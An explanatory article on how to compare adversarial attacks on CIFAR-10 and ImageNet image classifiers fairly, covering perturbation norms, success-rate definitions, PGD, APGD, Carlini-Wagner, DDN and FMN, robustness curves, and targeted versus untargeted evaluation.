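# Comparing adversarial attacks fairly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers: targeted and untargeted tests, success rate, perturbation size and sparsity

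## What a comparison of attacks measures

An adversarial attack is a procedure that makes small changes to an input so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. A paper that introduces a new attack on image classifiers usually includes a table showing that the new attack outperforms earlier ones. The table compares how often each attack succeeds and how much it has to change the image. Both measurements depend on choices the tester makes before running the attacks, such as what counts as a success, how to measure a change, and which models to attack.

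### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and computes a number called a logit for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. For example, logits of 4.0 for "cat", 3.5 for "dog" and −1.0 for "ship" become 0.620, 0.376 and 0.004, and the prediction is "cat". To change the label, an attacker only has to close the gap of 0.5 between the "cat" and "dog" logits, and the new label need not have a high probability.

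*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example broadly, as an input that an adversary designs to force an erroneous output. For images, the adversarial example is the altered image, and the working definition also requires it to stay close to the original. Here x is the original image, y its correct class, x′ the altered image and δ = x′ − x the perturbation. An untargeted attack succeeds if the predicted class of x′ is anything other than y. A targeted attack fixes a wrong class t in advance and succeeds only if the predicted class is t. In both cases, every value of x′ must stay between 0 and 1 for x′ to be a valid image.

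Most papers require that the model classify the original x correctly, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, some accept any x′ that the model labels differently from x, even if the label for x was wrong.

### What the attacker can see

Attacks also differ in the information they use. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four types. A white-box attack can use the model's architecture, parameters and gradients. The gradient is the most useful information an attacker can have, because it gives the direction in which to change all the pixel values at once to increase the model's error most quickly. A score-based attack can use only the output probabilities, so it must estimate useful directions by testing how changes to the image affect them. A decision-based attack can use only the predicted class. A transfer-based attack builds adversarial examples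 on a substitute model, without using the target model during the search, and relies on these examples often fooling other models too. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark for attacks without access to the model's internals, uses the last three types as its main categories.

Decision-based attacks are the hardest to carry out because almost every small change to an image leaves the label the same, which gives no information about what to change next. The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), avoids this problem by starting from a large perturbation that already causes an error and shrinking it, keeping only steps after which the image is still misclassified. According to Carlini and colleagues, it often finds perturbations about as small as those found by the best white-box attacks, but it needs many more queries to the model.

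### The datasets and the models

Most of these tests use two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky created with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, has 60,000 colour images, 10,000 of them for testing, in 10 classes such as "airplane", "frog" and "truck". Each image is 32×32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual competition that made ImageNet a standard benchmark. The 2012 version has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Models usually receive a crop of 224×224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, 49 times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image.

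The classifiers under attack are mostly convolutional networks or vision transformers. Convolutional networks process an image through layers that combine neighbouring pixels. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the most common kind, the ResNet. It adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so the block has to learn only a correction. This made it practical to train networks with as many as 152 layers on ImageNet. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a vision transformer that cuts the image into square patches, typically 16×16 pixels, and feeds the sequence of patches to a transformer, an architecture that was already standard for text. A 224×224 image gives 196 patches, and each can exchange information with every other in every layer, whereas a convolutional layer works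 locally. The paper's best ImageNet results used images 512 or 518 pixels wide, and a 512×512 image has about five times as many values as the usual 224×224 crop.

### Four ways to measure a perturbation

The size of a perturbation is nearly always an ℓp norm. For p of 1 or more, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula

‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p),

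where n is the number of values in the image. Four cases matter in practice:

- ℓ0 is the number of values that differ from the original, regardless of by how much. The formula does not cover this case, and strictly speaking ℓ0 is not a norm, but everyone calls it one.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
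- ℓ∞ is the largest single change.

One perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image might change 10 values by 0.8 each, enough to take a nearly black value to nearly white. Another might change all 3,072 values of the same image by 8/255 each, or 8 steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The first has an ℓ2 norm of √(10 × 0.8²) = 2.53, and the second has an ℓ2 norm of √(3,072 × (8/255)²) = 1.74.

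| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 values changed by 0.8 | 10 | 8 | 2.53 | 0.8 |
| 3,072 values changed by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |

The first perturbation is smaller in ℓ0 and ℓ1, and the second is smaller in ℓ2 and ℓ∞, so "the attack with the smaller perturbation" is meaningful only for a stated norm. An attack that minimises ℓ0 will tend to produce a perturbation like the one in the first row, and an attack that works under an ℓ∞ limit will tend to produce one like the second, so each will look bad when measured in the other's norm.

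ℓ0 comparisons can also mislead because papers count changes differently. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, and treat a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs. Other authors count the colour values themselves. The 10 changed values in the example could therefore count as anywhere from 4 to 10 changed pixels.

No norm can be used to determine which of the two altered images a person would find more noticeable. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric perfectly measures human perceptual similarity, and they decline to pick a best one. Researchers still use these norms because they are exact and easy to compute.

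### Success rate, robust accuracy and the customary budgets

A test usually sets a budget ε, the largest perturbation it allows in a stated norm. The attack success rate, or ASR, is then the share of test images on which the attack finds an adversarial example within that budget. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark that ranks attacks, write it as

ASR(ε) = (number of test images with d ≤ ε) / (number of test images),

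where d is the size of the perturbation with which the attack fooled the model on that image. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly, and for an untargeted attack it equals 1 − ASR(ε). For this to work at ε = 0, where robust accuracy is just the model's ordinary accuracy, an image that the model already gets wrong has to count as a success with d = 0.

Dong and colleagues define untargeted ASR differently, dividing by the number of images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack then causes it to misclassify 450 of those. By the first definition, the ASR is (100 + 450)/1,000 = 55%. By the second, it is 450/900 = 50%. Robust accuracy is 45% in both cases, so it is safer to compare across papers. Robust accuracy can't be calculated from targeted ASR alone, because an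 image that isn't assigned to the target class may still be assigned to another wrong class.

Some papers set further limits on what counts as a success. *STROKE* (2026), which presents a gradient-free attack, counts only successes found within 5,000 or 10,000 queries, so its ASR depends on the query limit as well as the images.

For two of the norms the field has settled on customary budgets. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, used all four of them:

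| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (0.031) | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 (0.016) | 3.0 |

The ImageNet ℓ2 budget of 3.0 is six times the CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, but it covers 49 times as many values. Spread evenly over the whole image, the budgets allow a change of about 2.0/255 per value on a 224×224 ImageNet crop and about 2.3/255 on CIFAR-10. In the earlier example, the first perturbation exceeds the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ budget by a factor of 25, and the second just fits it. Both far exceed the ℓ2 budget.

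Such limits are meant to prevent a perturbation from changing what the picture shows, and they are well below the size at which it would. Carlini and colleagues note that ℓ∞ noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, and that at 0.5 an attacker can turn any image a uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

### Why neither number ranks attacks alone

Every altered image that fits within a small budget also fits within a larger one, so a larger budget can only make success easier. Carlini and colleagues treat a success rate that falls as the budget grows as a sign that the attack is faulty. The effect of the budget can be very large. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports one attack's success rate at four ℓ∞ budgets, averaged over three commercial models that handle both images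 and text: 4.0% at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. These models are not CIFAR-10 or ImageNet classifiers, but larger budgets include smaller ones for those classifiers too. A reader who saw only "80%" and "4%", without the budgets, would take them for two very different attacks.

Average perturbation size can also mislead when it is reported without a success rate. Suppose attack A succeeds on only the 20 easiest of 100 images, with an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.2. Attack B succeeds on all 100 with an average of 0.6, but needs only 0.15 on A's 20 images. A has the lower average, although B did better on every image. Average size becomes informative once the attacks succeed on the same images. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend it for attacks with no limit on perturbation size. Such attacks should reach 100% success, because in the worst case they can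 replace the image with one from another class.

Even a success rate reported with its perturbation budget, ε, describes the attack only at that budget. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that an attack may do well at one value of ε and poorly at others.

### Which attack is stronger, and which model is more robust

Researchers can use the same figures to answer two different questions, and papers do not always distinguish between them. Croce and Hein tested dozens of defended models with four attacks. Two are versions of APGD, which repeatedly moves the image along the gradient and pulls it back inside the perturbation budget. One version raises the model's general classification loss (APGD-CE), and the other tries nine target classes in turn. FAB, also run against nine target classes, looks for the smallest perturbation that works. Square Attack is score-based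 and uses random search. AutoAttack combines all four and counts an image as broken if any one of them breaks it. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, for models published by Madry and colleagues in 2018 and by Kim and Wang in 2020.

| Model | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD, targeted | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
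| Madry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Kim and Wang | 91.51 | 56.64 | 35.93 | 35.41 | 61.30 | 34.22 |

Each row compares attacks on one model, and the strongest attack is the one that leaves the lowest accuracy. On the Madry model, the results of the three gradient-based attacks are within half a point of each other, so a test on that model alone would barely distinguish them. On the Kim and Wang model, APGD-CE leaves accuracy about 21 points higher than either targeted attack does. The two targeted attacks also rank differently on the two models.

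Reading down a column compares models, and now the highest number is best. The Kim and Wang model seems almost 12 points more robust under APGD-CE but is about 10 points less robust under AutoAttack, because APGD-CE missed many adversarial examples. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of models, that true robust accuracy covers every perturbation within the budget, so an attack can give only an upper bound on it. A weak attack gives a loose bound, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

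Measuring a model's robustness and ranking attacks require different experiments. Someone measuring robustness should use the strongest attacks available and may combine them freely. Ranking attacks requires a separate result for each one, on the same images, on several models, and with the same resources.

Published comparisons of attacks have seldom met that standard. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench because papers kept reporting that a new attack outperformed earlier ones, under conditions that differed from paper to paper. Some papers report the success rate at a fixed budget and others the median perturbation, and they test different sets of models. Many use rewritten versions of older attacks without checking them against the original code, and some of those versions contain errors. Computation also varies, even between attacks that run for the same number of iterations. An iteration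 often takes one forward pass to compute the logits and one backward pass to compute the gradient, but some attacks also restart from several points or tune their own settings, which adds many passes that the iteration count doesn't include.

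## Putting fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks on one curve

Papers report different scores partly because the attacks solve different problems. A fixed-budget attack looks for the most damaging perturbation within a given size, and is usually scored by its success rate at that size. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and is usually scored by the mean or median size. No formula converts one score into the other. But with either kind of attack, a tester can record the size of the smallest perturbation that fooled the model on each image, and draw the same kind of curve from those sizes.

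### The two optimisation problems

In the untargeted case, the fixed-budget problem is

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖p ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1,

where L is a loss, a number that rises as the model's output moves away from the correct class y. The minimum-norm problem turns the size into the objective and the error into a constraint:

minimise ‖δ‖p subject to predicted class of x + δ ≠ y and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

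A targeted attack requires the predicted class to equal the target t, and its loss measures how far the output is from t.

The fixed-budget problem is easier than the minimum-norm problem, as Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) explain in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. Its constraints concern only the perturbation δ, so the algorithm can move δ back to a permitted value whenever a step breaks them. The minimum-norm problem constrains the model's prediction, and no simple calculation gives the nearest image with a different label. The predicted class also changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Minimum-norm attacks differ mainly in how they handle this constraint.

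### Three losses

Most gradient-based attacks use one of three losses. Write z₁, z₂, … for the logits and p₁, p₂, … for the softmax probabilities. Croce and Hein give the untargeted versions, all of which the attack tries to raise:

- Cross-entropy is −log p_y, the usual training loss for classifiers.
- The logit difference is the largest wrong logit minus z_y. It is positive exactly when the model is wrong.
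- The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) is the logit difference divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits.

Cross-entropy has a weakness that the earlier cat, dog and ship example can illustrate. Multiplying all the logits by 10 or 100 never changes a prediction, so it makes the classifier neither more nor less robust. It does change the losses:

| Logits (cat, dog, ship) | 1 − p_cat | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR |
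|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 3.5, −1.0 | 0.380 | 0.478 | −0.5 | −0.10 |
| 40, 35, −10 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | −5 | −0.10 |
| 400, 350, −100 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²² | −50 | −0.10 |

The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits. The weight on the correct class is −(1 − p_y), and the weights on the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y. When the model is very confident, all of these weights are close to zero, and rounding can make the whole gradient exactly zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. Croce and Hein ran 100 iterations of a cross-entropy attack on a published CIFAR-10 defence at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which left the classifier's decisions unchanged, revealed much lower robustness.

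The logit difference keeps a usable gradient in such cases, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. DLR removes that dependence. Its targeted version replaces the largest wrong logit with z_t and divides by the largest logit minus the average of the third and fourth largest logits. It therefore needs at least four classes.

In a targeted attack, cross-entropy becomes less effective late in the search. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) proved in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* that its gradient approaches zero as the model becomes confident in the target class. Cross-entropy works well near the start because it lowers the current class's score and raises the target's at the same time. A minimum-norm attack stays close to the point where the label changes, so the shrinking gradient affects it less than an attack that tries to build up as much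 confidence as its budget allows.

### Fixed-budget attacks: PGD and APGD

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard fixed-budget attack. Madry and colleagues made it the basis of their defence in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). It works as follows:

1. Start from the original image or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, with one forward and one backward pass.
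3. Take a step of fixed size η that raises the loss. Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so every pixel value moves by the same amount.
4. Project the result back into the budget, clip all values to between 0 and 1, and return to step 2.

Suppose a pixel value starts at 0.500, the ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 (0.031) and the step size is a quarter of that. If the gradient keeps the same sign, four steps take the value to 0.531. A fifth step would take it to 0.539, but the projection returns it to 0.531. Many pixel values end up at the limit this way.

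Croce and Hein found that the step size strongly affects PGD's results and that the loss often stops improving after a few iterations, so running PGD for longer may achieve little. In their alternative, Auto-PGD (APGD), the user sets only the number of iterations. The first step size is 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole permitted region. APGD also adds momentum by combining 75% of the new PGD step with 25% of the previous move.

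APGD checks whether to halve its step size at fixed checkpoints, which the published formula puts at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 of a 100-iteration run. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss (fewer than 17 of 22 in the first period), or if the previous checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. The search therefore moves from broad exploration to refining its best result.

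Croce and Hein compared both attacks with all three losses on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The table gives average robust accuracy in per cent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The PGD column shows results for the version that most often did best, which used momentum and a step size of ε/4.

| Loss | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84 | 54.00 |
| Logit difference | 50.42 | 49.46 |
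| DLR | 50.47 | 48.53 |

Switching PGD from cross-entropy to the logit difference lowers the average by 4.4 points. Switching from PGD to APGD with the same loss lowers it by only 0.8 to 1.9 points. A comparison of PGD and APGD that uses a different loss for each would therefore mostly measure the difference between the losses. Some large differences on individual models don't show up in the averages. The logit difference did up to 21% worse than DLR, and never more than 5% better.

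### Minimum-norm attacks: Carlini–Wagner, DDN and FMN

The Carlini–Wagner attack replaces the constraint on the prediction with a penalty. For ℓ2, Carlini and Wagner minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(largest logit other than z_t − z_t, −κ).

The function f is positive until the target class t has the highest logit. With κ = 0, it then stays at zero, and the attack only has to reduce the size of the perturbation. A larger κ requires a more confident error, so a test of minimum perturbation size should use κ = 0. In the untargeted version, f uses z_y minus the largest wrong logit.

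The attack keeps pixel values valid by writing each value of the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1. It then searches over w using Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes.

Choosing c is difficult. If c is too small, the search ends without finding an adversarial example, and if it is too large, the search puts too much weight on reducing f and produces a larger perturbation than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use a binary search to find the smallest c that works, running the whole optimisation again for each value. The best c varies greatly between images. Rony and colleagues found values from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

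Rony and colleagues designed DDN, short for Decoupled Direction and Norm, to avoid that search. DDN keeps a current radius, which starts at 1, and repeats four operations:

1. Take a step along the cross-entropy gradient, rescaled to a set length. The length shrinks from 1 to 0.01 over the run.
2. Reduce the radius by 5% if the current image fools the model, or increase it by 5% if it does not.
3. Rescale the perturbation so that its ℓ2 norm equals the radius exactly.
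4. Clip the pixel values to the valid range and round them to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file.

At the end, DDN returns the smallest perturbation that worked. An increase followed by a decrease multiplies the radius by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the radius shrinks slowly even when the attack alternates between success and failure. One hundred decreases in a row would take it from 1 to about 0.006, close to the smallest change an 8-bit image can hold.

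On 1,000 ImageNet images, the Carlini–Wagner attack with nine values of c and up to 10,000 iterations for each took over 35 hours and found untargeted perturbations with a mean ℓ2 norm of 0.469. DDN with 100 iterations took under 10 minutes and achieved a mean norm of 0.383, but failed on 0.4% of the images. With 300 iterations, it succeeded on all of them with a mean norm of 0.375.

DDN works only for ℓ2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ with the Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) attack. FMN alternately updates the radius and the perturbation, and it uses the logit difference as its loss instead of cross-entropy.

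Until it finds an adversarial example, FMN sets the radius by estimating the distance to the nearest one. It divides the gap between the correct logit and the largest wrong logit by the size of the gap's gradient, then adds the result to the current perturbation size. In the cat and dog example the gap is 0.5, so if the gradient has an ℓ2 length of 2, the estimated distance is 0.25. For other norms, FMN measures the gradient in the dual norm, which is ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ perturbation. Once it has found an adversarial example, FMN lowers the radius by a small percentage after each success and raises it by a small percentage after each failure. These percentages shrink during the run, and the radius after a success never exceeds the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far. *HO-FMN* (2024), which adds automatic tuning to FMN, starts with an unlimited radius instead.

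FMN updates the perturbation with a gradient step and projects the result back only if it lies outside the radius. DDN always rescales the perturbation to the exact radius, which works badly for norms that favour a few large changes. For ℓ0, FMN's projection keeps the largest changes and sets the rest to zero.

FMN and DDN perform similarly for ℓ2, and tuning can change which one finds smaller perturbations. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, Pintor and colleagues ran each attack with several settings and kept the best result for each image, which gave a median perturbation size of 0.61 for FMN and 0.64 for DDN. With one setting for all images, the medians were 0.67 for FMN and 0.66 for DDN.

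### Why the usual scores do not match

A fixed-budget attack is not designed to minimize the perturbation within its budget. If a perturbation of 2/255 would fool the model but the budget is 8/255, PGD will usually keep raising the loss until many pixel values have changed by the full 8/255. Its average perturbation size therefore mostly reflects the tester's chosen budget. Comparing this average with that of FMN or DDN, which do minimize perturbation size, would unfairly make PGD look wasteful.

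Success rate without a budget is also a poor common score, because most minimum-norm attacks succeed on nearly every image. In the untargeted CIFAR-10 tests by Rony and colleagues, every attack had a success rate between 99.7% and 100%, so this measure barely distinguished them.

Papers on minimum-norm attacks therefore compare sizes, but they treat failures in different ways. Carlini and Wagner average over successes only, which can make a weaker attack look better. They tried several versions of f on MNIST, attacking each image towards the target class that was hardest to reach. A version based on softmax probabilities had a mean ℓ2 distance of 2.93 but succeeded on just 18% of the images. The version based on logits, which they chose, had a mean of 6.03 and succeeded on all of them.

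Smaller gaps in success rate can also matter. In a targeted test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, again with the hardest target for each, Rony and colleagues limited both attacks to 100 iterations. The Carlini–Wagner attack had a mean of 0.4159 over its successes, and DDN had 0.4170. But Carlini–Wagner failed on 42 images and DDN on none. If those 42 images needed more than about 0.44 on average, then DDN's mean on the other 958 was below 0.4159. That seems likely, since they were the images on which the other attack failed. (The calculation assumes that the hardest target was the same for both attacks.)

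### Ten images and two attacks

For example, suppose a model classifies ten images correctly, and two attacks find the following smallest ℓ2 distances. A dash means the attack failed.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Attack B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | – | – | – |

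Attack B doesn't beat attack A on any image. Yet A's mean is 8.0/10 = 0.80, and B's mean over its successes is 3.5/7 = 0.50. B looks better because its average excludes the three hardest images, on which it failed.

Counting failures as infinitely large distances removes this advantage. Pintor and colleagues do this when they calculate medians, and they count images that the model already gets wrong as distance 0. The median is then the budget at which the attack fools the model on half of the images. In the example, the median for both attacks is 0.65, halfway between 0.6 and 0.7. The two attacks now look equally good, because the median doesn't depend on how far away the hardest images are or whether the attack ever succeeded on them.

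A mean can't include infinite values. A tester could replace each failure with a large finite distance, but the mean would then depend on that distance. If each failure counts as 10, B's mean is 3.35, and if each counts as 20, it is 6.35. Rony and colleagues use a finite penalty only for their untargeted medians, counting a failure as the distance from the original image to a uniform grey one. A median usually avoids the problem, since the exact penalty doesn't affect it as long as most attacks succeed and the penalty is larger than the middle value in the sorted list of distances.

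The success rate at one budget may also not show the difference between the attacks. At a budget of 0.5, both succeed on four images out of ten. They tie at any budget below 1.0, and A is ahead from 1.0 upwards.

### The robustness curve

The robustness curve shows all of these budgets together by plotting robust accuracy against ε. An image still counts as correct at ε if d, the smallest distance at which the attack fooled the model on it, is larger than ε. For the ten images, this gives:

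| Budget ε | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy under A | 100% | 90% | 60% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Robust accuracy under B | 100% | 90% | 60% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The curves coincide up to a budget of 0.8 and then separate. B's curve stays at 30% however large the budget becomes, so B's failures are visible. A plot that stopped at 0.8 would show no difference between A and B. Carlini and colleagues recommend extending the horizontal axis until the attacks reach 100% success.

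The usual scores can all be read from this curve. The success rate at a given budget is one minus the curve's height there, and the median perturbation size is the point where the curve falls to 50%. A tester can also run a minimum-norm attack once and choose the budget afterwards. Pintor and colleagues used this to compare FMN with PGD at fixed budgets on two ordinary ImageNet networks. They gave each attack 1,000 queries, counted as forward passes. The table gives success rates in per cent.

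| Norm and budget | ResNet-18, PGD | ResNet-18, FMN | VGG-16, PGD | VGG-16, FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, 1.0 | 31.4 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 39.8 |
| ℓ2, 0.15 | 61.7 | 65.8 | 61.4 | 66.2 |
| ℓ∞, 0.0004 | 51.0 | 55.2 | 49.0 | 49.0 |

FMN matched or beat PGD in every case, even though PGD was run at exactly the budget used for scoring. But the budgets are very small. The ℓ∞ budget is about one-fortieth of the customary 4/255, which puts the comparison near the middle of the curve for undefended models. The result does not show which attack is better on adversarially trained models at the usual budgets.

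If two curves cross, their order depends on the budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used AutoAttack in *Adversarial Frontiers* to rank models at different budgets, and found that moving away from the customary budget changed the position of nearly every model. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of their 20 models moved by at least five places. The curves of two attacks on one model can also cross, for example if one attack finds very small perturbations on easy images and the other succeeds more often on hard ones.

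A curve does not show which images an attack succeeds on at a given distance. Two attacks could have identical curves but succeed at small distances on different images, in which case running both would be more useful than running either alone. Each attack's distance for every image is therefore worth keeping. Taking the smaller of the two distances for each image gives the curve for the combined attacks, and taking the smallest across all tested attacks gives the empirical frontier.

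### Converting a fixed-budget attack

A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each image directly. With a fixed-budget attack, the tester has to find the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds. Dong and colleagues did this with a binary search over ε for each image. AttackBench uses a similar search in two stages.

It starts from ε = 100 for ℓ0, 10 for ℓ1, 1 for ℓ2 and 1/255 for ℓ∞. After a failure it doubles ε, and after a success it halves it. Once it has one budget that fails and one that succeeds, it repeatedly tests the midpoint between them. Suppose that an ℓ∞ attack succeeds on an image at any budget of 5.3/255 or more. In units of 1/255, the ten steps are:

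| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget tested | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.25 | 5.375 | 5.3125 |
| Success? | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The search ends at 5.3125/255, and the true threshold lies between 5.25/255 and 5.3125/255. A single test at 8/255 would have recorded only a success.

The search has drawbacks. Cinà and colleagues allow each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image in total, so each of the ten steps gets about 200, or 100 iterations of PGD. An ordinary fixed-budget test could use all 2,000 on one value of ε. The search also assumes that attacks succeed more easily as the budget grows. If the attack misses an adversarial example at one budget by chance, the search moves to larger budgets and may never return to that one. Each image also needs its own budget at each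 step, and only one of the six public attack libraries in AttackBench, AdvLib, supports that for fixed-budget attacks.

Even so, converted attacks can do very well. A version of APGD came first on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in AttackBench's ℓ∞ rankings, which are based on the whole curve, ahead of FMN and other attacks designed to search for small perturbations.

APGD-min, which Scionis and colleagues introduced in 2026, makes the search part of the attack. It keeps APGD's gradient steps but changes the radius for each image during a single run. The initial radius comes from the same kind of distance estimate that FMN uses. APGD-min then shrinks the radius towards the size of the best perturbation so far after a success, and expands it after a failure. These changes become smaller during the run, and the step size changes in proportion to the radius. At checkpoints, APGD-min can halve the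 step size and restart from the best adversarial example. It therefore builds on its earlier results, whereas the AttackBench search begins a new attack at every budget.

Scionis and colleagues put APGD-min in a pool of attacks and automatically divided a limited number of queries among them, counting forward and backward passes. They gave more queries to whichever attack improved the combined curve most per query. With 4,000 queries per norm, APGD-min received 2,900 for ℓ1, 1,600 for ℓ2 and 3,200 for ℓ∞. It evidently found smaller perturbations that the rest of the pool missed, but the allocation does not show how it would rank on its own.

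For attacks that return only success or failure at one budget, a coarser method is to test several budgets and join the results with straight lines. Scionis and colleagues reconstructed AutoAttack's curve this way, using ten budgets per model. The resulting curve is approximate, and the method does not give an exact distance for any image.

For any attack method, a distance should count only if the altered image fools the model. A failed PGD run still returns an image within the budget, so a program that checked only the size of the perturbation would record a success. Cinà and colleagues therefore define the success rate to require both a wrong prediction and a perturbation no larger than ε.

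### Which images to count

The choice of denominator changes both the success rate and the start of the curve. At d = 0, the curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy if the test includes images that the model already misclassified, and at 100% if it excludes them.

Add two such images to the ten in the example. Attack A's scores change as follows:

| Score for attack A | Correctly classified images only (10) | All images (12) |
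|---|---|---|
| Success rate at ε = 0.5 | 40% | 50% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | 60% | 50% |
| Median distance | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Mean distance | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The same attack looks stronger on every score when the test includes all the images. For an untargeted attack, multiplying robust accuracy on the correctly classified images by the model's ordinary accuracy gives robust accuracy on all images, here 60% × 10/12 = 50%. Medians and means are harder to convert without the individual distances.

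Published tables sometimes include misclassified images for one dataset and exclude them for another. Rony and colleagues attacked the first 1,000 test images of CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet they chose 1,000 images that the model classified correctly. Their CIFAR-10 model was 85.5% accurate, so about 145 of the 1,000 images probably needed no perturbation. The median perturbation size over all 1,000 would then fall at about the 42nd percentile for correctly classified images, compared with the 50th on ImageNet.

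If two attacks are run on the same model and images, counting misclassified images as successes at distance zero adds the same number of successes to both. This cannot reverse their ranking by success rate at one budget, but it can reverse their ranking by median distance. Suppose attack C needs distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 on five correctly classified images, and attack D needs 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0. D has the lower median, 0.5 against 0.6. Including two misclassified images reduces C's median to 0.2 and D's to 0.4, so C then has the lower median.

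Misclassified images can also lead an attack to report a false success. Cinà and colleagues write the minimum-norm constraint as a change from the model's original prediction, while Pintor and colleagues require a class other than the correct one. The two constraints differ only when the original prediction is wrong. In that case, an attack that requires only a changed prediction could succeed by moving the image to its correct class. Recording d = 0 for these images before running the attack avoids this.

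## Choosing between untargeted and targeted tests

A tester can draw a robustness curve for an untargeted or targeted attack, but the two curves measure different things. An untargeted attack can stop at the nearest wrong class, while a targeted attack has to reach one particular class, which may be much further away. The difference in distance depends on the image, the number of classes and the rule for choosing the target.

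### How the two distances are related

For an image x with correct class y, let D be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model predict any class other than y. Let D_t be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes it predict a particular class t. Then

D = the minimum of D_t over all wrong classes t.

Any perturbation that makes the model predict a wrong class t is also an untargeted success, so D is at most D_t for every t. The smallest untargeted perturbation, of size D, makes the model predict some wrong class, s. That perturbation is also a targeted success for s, so D_s is at most D. Therefore, D equals the smallest D_t.

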